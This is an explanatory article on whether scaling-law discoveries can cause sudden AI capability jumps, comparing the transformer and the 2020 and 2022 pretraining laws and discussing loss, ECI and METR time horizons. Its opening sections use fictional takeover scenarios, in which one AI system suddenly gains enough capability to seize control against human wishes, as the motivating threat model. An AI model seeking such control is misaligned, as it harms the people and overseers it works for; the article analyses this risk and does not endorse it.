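# Scaling-law discoveries as a route to sudden AI capability gains, compared with the transformer and chain-of-thought reasoning

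## Scaling laws and how a jump in capability is measured

A scaling law is a fitted formula that describes how an AI system's performance changes as its developers use more of some input, such as computing power, data or thinking time. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit scaling laws to the results of small experiments and use them to plan training runs that cost far more.

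Scaling laws also appear in stories about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes. Some of these stories begin with the discovery of a new scaling law that makes one system far stronger almost at once. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the imagined law lets a system think better by running on more machines at the same time. This idea can be compared with several real discoveries that changed the course of AI. Whether any of them made AI much stronger at once depends a good deal on what is measured, because the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of systems.

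### The power law

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in a large body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

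Pretraining loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, or 8 in this example.

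Over a wide range of compute, loss roughly follows a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not fully predictable. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put E at 1.9 for their small-scale experiments and subtracted it before fitting their curves. The other term, A × C^(−b), shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent b sets how fast.

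Exponents for language models are small, so reducing the loss takes large increases in compute. If b = 0.05, doubling the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by only about 3 percent, and halving that part takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If b = 0.06, halving it takes about a hundred thousand times as much, so raising the exponent by just 0.01 cuts the compute needed by about nine-tenths.

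The same change looks much smaller in calendar time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes a little under ten years and a hundred-thousand-fold increase a little over eight, so the better exponent brings the same result forward by about 20 months.

### What a discovery can change

Researchers usually express the size of a discovery as a compute-equivalent gain, a measure that Davidson and colleagues set out in 2023. It is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 10^21, the gain is 10. Gundlach and colleagues let the gain vary with scale by writing it as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old method with compute C.

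Many discoveries reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so f(C) is constant and the curve keeps its exponent. Gundlach and colleagues tested several of these on small transformers (the transformer is the neural network design that nearly all large language models use). They varied one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. One set of improvements would have given a 21.7-fold reduction if each had kept its separate effect, but the combination gave only 7.9-fold. A transformer with the newer components and one without them had nearly the same exponent across the sizes tested, though these models were tiny, with at most about 29 million parameters.

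A better exponent gives a compute-equivalent gain that grows with the compute used. Suppose a method with exponent 0.06 and one with exponent 0.05 do equally well at some modest amount of compute. At a thousand times that amount, the better exponent is worth a factor of about 3, and at a million times, a factor of 10. Such a discovery might look unimportant in a small experiment. How suddenly the gain arrives depends on who tries the method and when. If the field adopts it early and scales up year by year, the gain arrives gradually, but a company that first tried it on its largest cluster could get the whole gain in one training run.

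A figure for a scale-dependent gain is close to meaningless without the scale and the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential relative to one reference method and be zero relative to another. A thousandfold gain for the largest training runs may be tenfold for someone working on a few machines.

The remaining possibility is a new input that developers had hardly been using and that improves performance when they use more of it. The real example is test-time compute, the compute a model uses while it answers. A discovery like this can add a second curve without changing the old loss curve. It can also produce gains quickly, because an input that starts near zero can grow a thousandfold on existing hardware. Multiplying training compute by a thousand takes about five years at the historical rate, because companies must build the data centers first. Once developers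 have used up the spare capacity, further growth in the new input also has to wait for money and chips. Of all the ways a discovery can help, this one seems the most natural source of a sudden gain, and the imagined law in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is of this kind.

### Loss, ECI and time horizon

Loss is the most clearly defined of the common measures and has the longest record of regular behavior. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI and wants developers to compare their models by loss.

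The biggest weakness of loss as a measure is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for solving problems and behaving as they want. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, points out that loss does not depend on that stage at all. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists almost the same loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o (about 0.904) and its later model o3 (about 0.902). On Anthropic's own index of capability, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876, but scored only 137, so judging by loss alone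 would have missed o3's gain and overrated GPT-4.5.

Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, measures what models can do by combining their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number per model. The method resembles the one behind IQ tests. Each model has a capability m, each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness s, and the expected score is σ(s × (m − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A program searches for the values of m, d and s that best reproduce all the scores. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

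The zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 is not "15 percent better" than 130. Even whether two ten-point gaps are the same size depends on the choice of S-curve. Since 2024, many new benchmarks have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which newer models do best, so part of any upward bend in the ECI could come from the change in tests. The ECI still ranks models well, and it captures the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out.

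METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. Rein gives examples of task lengths in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out which file probably contains a password takes a person seconds, and writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word codes takes an engineer about eight hours.

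The measure describes task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which an AI system can work alone. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidy enough for a computer to grade. The measure is also shaky for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and by May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

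That suite is now out of date, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement, which has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

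The apparent size of a capability gain depends heavily on the measure used. METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. In hours, that single update added more than all previous AI progress combined, but it amounted to only 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the pace of the time. On the ECI, the gap was five points, or about four months of progress. The estimates are also noisy. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5 hours to 66, which is consistent with anything from almost no gain to a more than thirteenfold one, so a single result is not enough to establish a jump.

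### Why a single task can change abruptly

A smooth fall in loss can go with a sharp change on a particular task. Many tasks count as done only if every step is right, so small gains in accuracy per step can greatly raise the completion rate. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

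Multiple-choice tests add a different kind of irregularity, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) studied in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, while the test score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of one wrong option from 0.15 to 0.35. Its loss on that question improves, but its answer changes from right to wrong.

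A takeover story needs a system to cross a threshold on the tasks that matter to its plot, such as breaking into well-defended computers. Critics can miss that this could happen while general capability improves smoothly. It is much harder to see how a system could cross dozens of unrelated thresholds in the same month without a jump in general capability, since different tasks have thresholds at different levels.

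### Jumps, changes of pace, and laws

That general level can move in two ways. A jump is a one-off gain worth years of progress at the earlier rate, arriving in one system or within a few months. A change of pace is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with no single large step. If capability has been rising by 6 ECI points a year, a jump of 12 points puts a new system two years ahead at once. If the rate instead rises to 14 points a year, roughly what Epoch AI measured after reasoning models appeared in 2024, capability takes 18 months to get 12 points above the old trend. By then, rivals have released their own models and everybody has had time to notice.

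Soon after a break, a jump is hard to tell apart from a faster trend, because one strong model above the old trend line could be a sign of either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record and checks how well each predicts later models. It found that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models included both a jump and a faster trend. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 look more like a faster trend alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February and by 0.156 a year after it.

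A frontier trend follows whichever company is ahead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the ECI record by company and found that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI alone, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025. These separate trends matter for scenarios in which one system pulls away from the rest, and the combined frontier can hide them.

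Finding a scaling law is different from inventing the method it describes. Fitting a curve to a set of trained models doesn't improve those models. The gain comes from what developers do once they know how much performance improves with more of some input. A corrected law can be valuable in itself if it shows that developers have been dividing their compute badly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the best-known correction, in 2022, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten across much of the range in use. But a method has to exist before anyone can fit a law to it. The transformer dates from 2017, and its best-known scaling laws came three years later.

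## The transformer, 2017

Eight researchers working at Google published the transformer in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017). They built it for machine translation, as a replacement for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. Its advantage over the older designs was modest at first and seems to have grown with the compute used to train each model, which makes it the clearest real example of a scale-dependent gain.

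### How an LSTM reads text

The leading recurrent design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM keeps a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. At position t it takes the vector for the current token and its own output from position t − 1. From these it computes a candidate z for the new memory and two gates, f and o, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. In a common version, which Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, use as their starting point, the update is:

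c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) × z_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here c is the memory and h is the output. The gate f sets how much of the old memory remains. If one entry of the memory is 0.8, its gate is 0.9 and the candidate is −1, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62. The gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the output, from which the model predicts the next token.

An LSTM's gates at each position depend on the output at the previous position, so the calculation has to run in order. GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, but an LSTM supplies only a small amount of work per position, and the chip cannot start on position 500 until it has finished position 499. Developers can use more of the chip's capacity by training on many texts at once, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that the chip's memory limits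 this when the texts are long. Long texts also make it harder to use information from early words, because anything the first word contributes to the prediction at position 500 has to survive 499 updates of the LSTM's fixed-size internal memory.

### How attention works

Attention lets the network combine information from any two positions directly. The best translation systems before 2017 added it to a recurrent network, and the transformer dropped the recurrent part.

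For each token, the network multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key represents what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself. The network then computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division by √d, long vectors would tend to produce very large scores, which make the weights hard to adjust during training.

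In a small example with the tokens "Anna thinks she", the query for "she" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "Anna", (1, −1, 1, −1) for "thinks" and (1, 1, 1, −1) for "she". The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing them by √4, the square root of the key length, gives 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), the output for "she" is about (6.7, 0.9), which comes mostly from "Anna".

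Nothing in this calculation needs the attention output for "thinks". The training text already exists in full, so a GPU can work out every position in one large matrix multiplication. The network sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and stops the model from reading the answer it is supposed to predict. Layers still run one after another, but the number of successive steps within a layer no longer grows with the length of the text. (A finished transformer still writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last.)

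A drawback of attention is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. This hardly mattered for translating single sentences, because attention needs fewer operations than recurrence when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, and vectors in the standard 2017 model had 512 entries. The full design also runs eight sets of attention in parallel in each layer, follows them with an ordinary feed-forward network, and adds a signal for word order, which attention by itself ignores.

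### From translation to GPT-3

Vaswani and colleagues tested two sizes of transformer on standard translation tasks. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
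| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Best earlier group of models | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base model trained for 12 hours and the big one for three and a half days, both on a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The big model led in quality by two points in German and half a point in French. The saving in compute was more striking, since the French result took about a fiftieth of what the best earlier group of models used.

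Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less training compute the transformer needed to match earlier systems. The base transformer matched a well-known 2014 system about 20 percent of the way through its training run, using 61 times less compute. It matched Google's 2016 system with 9 times less. The factor of 61 includes three years of work by the whole field, so the factor of 9 is closer to what the transformer added to the best systems of its day.

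Even that may overstate how much the design itself contributed. The transformer came with a set of training techniques that also worked on older networks. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), a Google team that included two of the transformer's inventors, report that a recurrent network trained with these techniques beat the transformer on both translation tasks. Hybrids of the two designs did better still. In the spring of 2018, someone judging by translation quality could reasonably have concluded that neither design was clearly better.

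The benefit of parallel training was already visible by 2018. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues split a transformer's training across 128 GPUs. After 85 minutes, it scored 29.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, higher than the original transformer had scored after three and a half days.

OpenAI then used the design for general text prediction. Its first GPT model appeared in 2018, followed by GPT-2 in 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion. GPT-2 was still cheap to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes an estimate that training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000.

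Most of the improvement over these years came from scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the published results of 231 language models. They attribute about 93 percent of the improvement between an early transformer language model of 2018 and GPT-3 to more parameters and data, and 7 percent to better algorithms. This split probably understates the transformer's contribution because, as they acknowledge, some of the gains from scaling may have depended on a design that could make good use of the extra compute.

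### Measuring the gap at different scales

Gundlach and colleagues tested that possibility directly in the single-component experiments mentioned earlier, which used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a normalization step (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) to the start of each layer. The Adam optimizer gave a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, a newer activation function gave 1.17, and different learning-rate schedules made less than a 5 percent difference.

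Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of these changes at once, to approximate the 2017 design. The combined effect was again smaller than the separate effects predict, a factor of 1.33 instead of the 3.55 obtained by multiplying them. They compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing one part from a system tuned around it exaggerates how much that part contributed.

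The main experiment compared whole designs at a range of sizes. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so most of the increase came with the switch from the LSTM.

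To reach a loss of 5.3, or 3.4 above the irreducible level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, or 2.5 above that level, it needed 29 times as much. The gap grows because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute (exponent 0.067) than the transformer's (0.093). Setting the two curves equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so each tenfold increase in C roughly doubles the gap. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

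Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the compute levels of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, all the innovations they considered together give a 3,360-fold improvement over the LSTM. The move from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the move to the transformer makes up 72 percent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic progress may come to a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

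*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found the same pattern earlier in speech recognition. The exponent was 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, and LSTMs did better at small sizes. The cause may be that an LSTM's fixed-size memory loses details that attention can still reach. That would explain why the LSTMs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as transformers did but fell behind on later tokens.

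### How far to trust the extrapolation

The gaps of 7.9 and 29 come from fits to small training runs. The figure of 352 requires extending those fits to more than ten thousand times the compute of the largest runs. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total of 3,360 could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale looks well supported, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction.

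The baseline matters as much as the slope, and Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse at every size they tried, but that is weak evidence about the best depth for a network a thousand times larger. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so there may be better LSTM settings that no one has found. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage, but the LSTM's training algorithm carried corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have handicapped it.

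The plain LSTM was also weaker than the best systems of 2017, which combined recurrence with attention. This may explain much of the difference between the extrapolated gap of 77 and Hernandez and Brown's factor of 9, although the first figure is for general text and the second is for translation.

More recent recurrent networks have outperformed transformers in some comparisons. Danieli and colleagues at Apple found a way to train LSTMs in parallel. Their method treats the updates at all positions as one system of equations, starts with a guess for every memory state, and corrects all the guesses together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than stepping through the text. With about 7 billion parameters, their adapted LSTM reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a transformer of similar size. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer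 and colleagues (2025), including LSTM co-inventor Hochreiter, compared transformers with another descendant of the LSTM in 672 training runs. The newer recurrent design had the lower loss at every level of compute they tested, up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Their main comparison used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which the compute needed for attention puts the transformer at a disadvantage.

According to the curves from Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM at this scale should need hundreds of times as much compute as a transformer. The results are compatible because the new networks differ greatly from the old LSTM. The Apple model simplifies the connections within the memory and places the LSTM inside the body of a modern transformer, with attention removed. Recurrence itself therefore cannot explain a gap of several hundred times. Much of the gap must come from the old design as a whole, including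 how its layers fit together.

In 2017, however, nobody knew how to build these newer networks, and the transformer was the design that could use the available hardware. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture this advantage, because it measures the number of operations, not how long they take. Even if an LSTM had needed as many FLOP as a transformer, training one the size of GPT-3 token by token would have been impractically slow.

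### The dispute over the 22,000-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a widely cited estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

The estimate comes from many kinds of published models and is very uncertain. The preprint gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time, while the conference version of Ho and colleagues gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues also caution that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. Their estimate for the transformer alone is 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a figure of 60, but this appears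 to be Hernandez and Brown's 61, which Ho and colleagues cite as an example.) The 7.2 estimate is low partly because their method assumes that a transformer cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a different problem, which is that companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, a statistical fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good algorithms let a company use less data, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year could appear as 16.5 percent under the first pattern or 93 percent under the second.

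There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. They divide by this exponent to get their rate of progress, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that they overstate the rate about ninefold. Because the correction applies to the yearly rate, it would divide the logarithm of 22,000 by nine. That leaves a total factor of about 3, which is less than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models. A full ninefold correction is therefore hard to believe, and Whitfill notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

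Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and their uncertainty range covers both. The more important disagreement is over how to interpret the number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical world in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except size until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale, Ho and colleagues' method would count that as another tenfold gain from algorithms, even though the algorithms had stayed the same. On this view, much of the apparently steady progress came from one discovery whose benefit grew with compute.

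### If the transformer had come later

The gains came gradually because developers had the transformer in 2017, when training runs were small. If it had first appeared in 2023, the first large run to use it could have gained the equivalent of about four years of growth in compute at once, based on the 352-fold estimate.

But a delay that long was unlikely, because a growing advantage becomes easier to notice. As Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of 2026. A better exponent would produce a sudden jump only if researchers overlooked the method while compute grew, perhaps because it performed worse than existing methods in small tests. In the speech results, for example, the LSTM was ahead of the transformer at small sizes.

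## The pretraining scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In January 2020, ten researchers at OpenAI published formulas that predict a transformer's loss from its size, its training data and its compute. Four months later the company presented GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of GPT-2, which it had designed with the help of those formulas. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, showed that the formulas had led developers to build models too large and train them on too little text. The laws made it look safe to spend far more on training, and that spending produced most of the gains that followed.

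### Power laws before 2020

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already found power laws in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, they split the training data into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on each. Error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for predicting the next word. At 0.066, halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text.

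Hestness and colleagues found almost the same exponent for word prediction in two quite different recurrent networks, and concluded that better designs lower the error without changing the exponent. But none of their language models was a transformer, and the LSTM comparison by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the conclusion was too general.

A developer could use these laws to estimate how much data reaching a target error would take. They did not cover how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, which a company has to decide before an expensive training run.

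### The 2020 law and its advice

Kaplan and colleagues took up that question. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and also varied the depth and width of the network, the length of the texts and the number of texts processed at once. (They left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a vector.) Loss followed three power laws, each of which holds when the other inputs are plentiful:

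- in the number of parameters, with exponent 0.076, so doubling the model cuts the loss by about 5 percent;
- in the number of tokens, with exponent 0.095, so doubling the data cuts it by about 6 percent;
- in compute, with exponent 0.050, if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. The ratio of width to depth could change by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

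Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that favoring model size looks odd at first, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The reasoning was that a larger model learns more from each token and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

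Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws and that the laws contradicted each other at large scale. If the amount of training text grows as slowly as C^0.27, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their predictions to fail at or before that point.

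### GPT-3 as a bet on scale

All ten of the scaling-law authors also worked on GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that, based on the law, the team trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). Its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule. Loss stayed close to the power law over two further orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's training compute was also within a factor of three of the point where the law was predicted to break down, which had seemed "many orders of magnitude away" in January.

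Few-shot learning surprised people. A user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model picks up the task without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word correctly after seeing its definition once. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered 4 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 30 percent. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes few-shot behavior as mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-3 was still weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

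On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 percent and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 percent. A team that tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it.

However, scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly across the eight model sizes. GPT-3's gains looked sudden mainly because OpenAI went from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters in one release.

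Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who doubted that further scaling would help. A recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5 percent on LAMBADA, and these researchers concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA result by 8 points without worked examples and by 18 with them. By early 2021, opinion had shifted. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of an expert workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, and that several expected the trend to continue.

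### Chinchilla and the 2022 correction

Other companies followed with models of 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

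One method trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and recorded which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50. Another fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses at each budget form a valley. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49. The third method fitted a formula to all the final losses:

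L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by training on finite text. Minimizing this for a fixed 6 × N × D gave an exponent of 0.46 for model size. All three methods imply that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. At the scale of the time, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two.

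Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, DeepMind's existing 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion tokens for Gopher.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
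| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, 5 examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Professional forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla was also four times smaller, so it needed much less compute to run. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla used a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. It also covers only one pair of large models. But the gains covered nearly every task, and the smaller-scale experiments support the same conclusion.

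### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. Partway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point.

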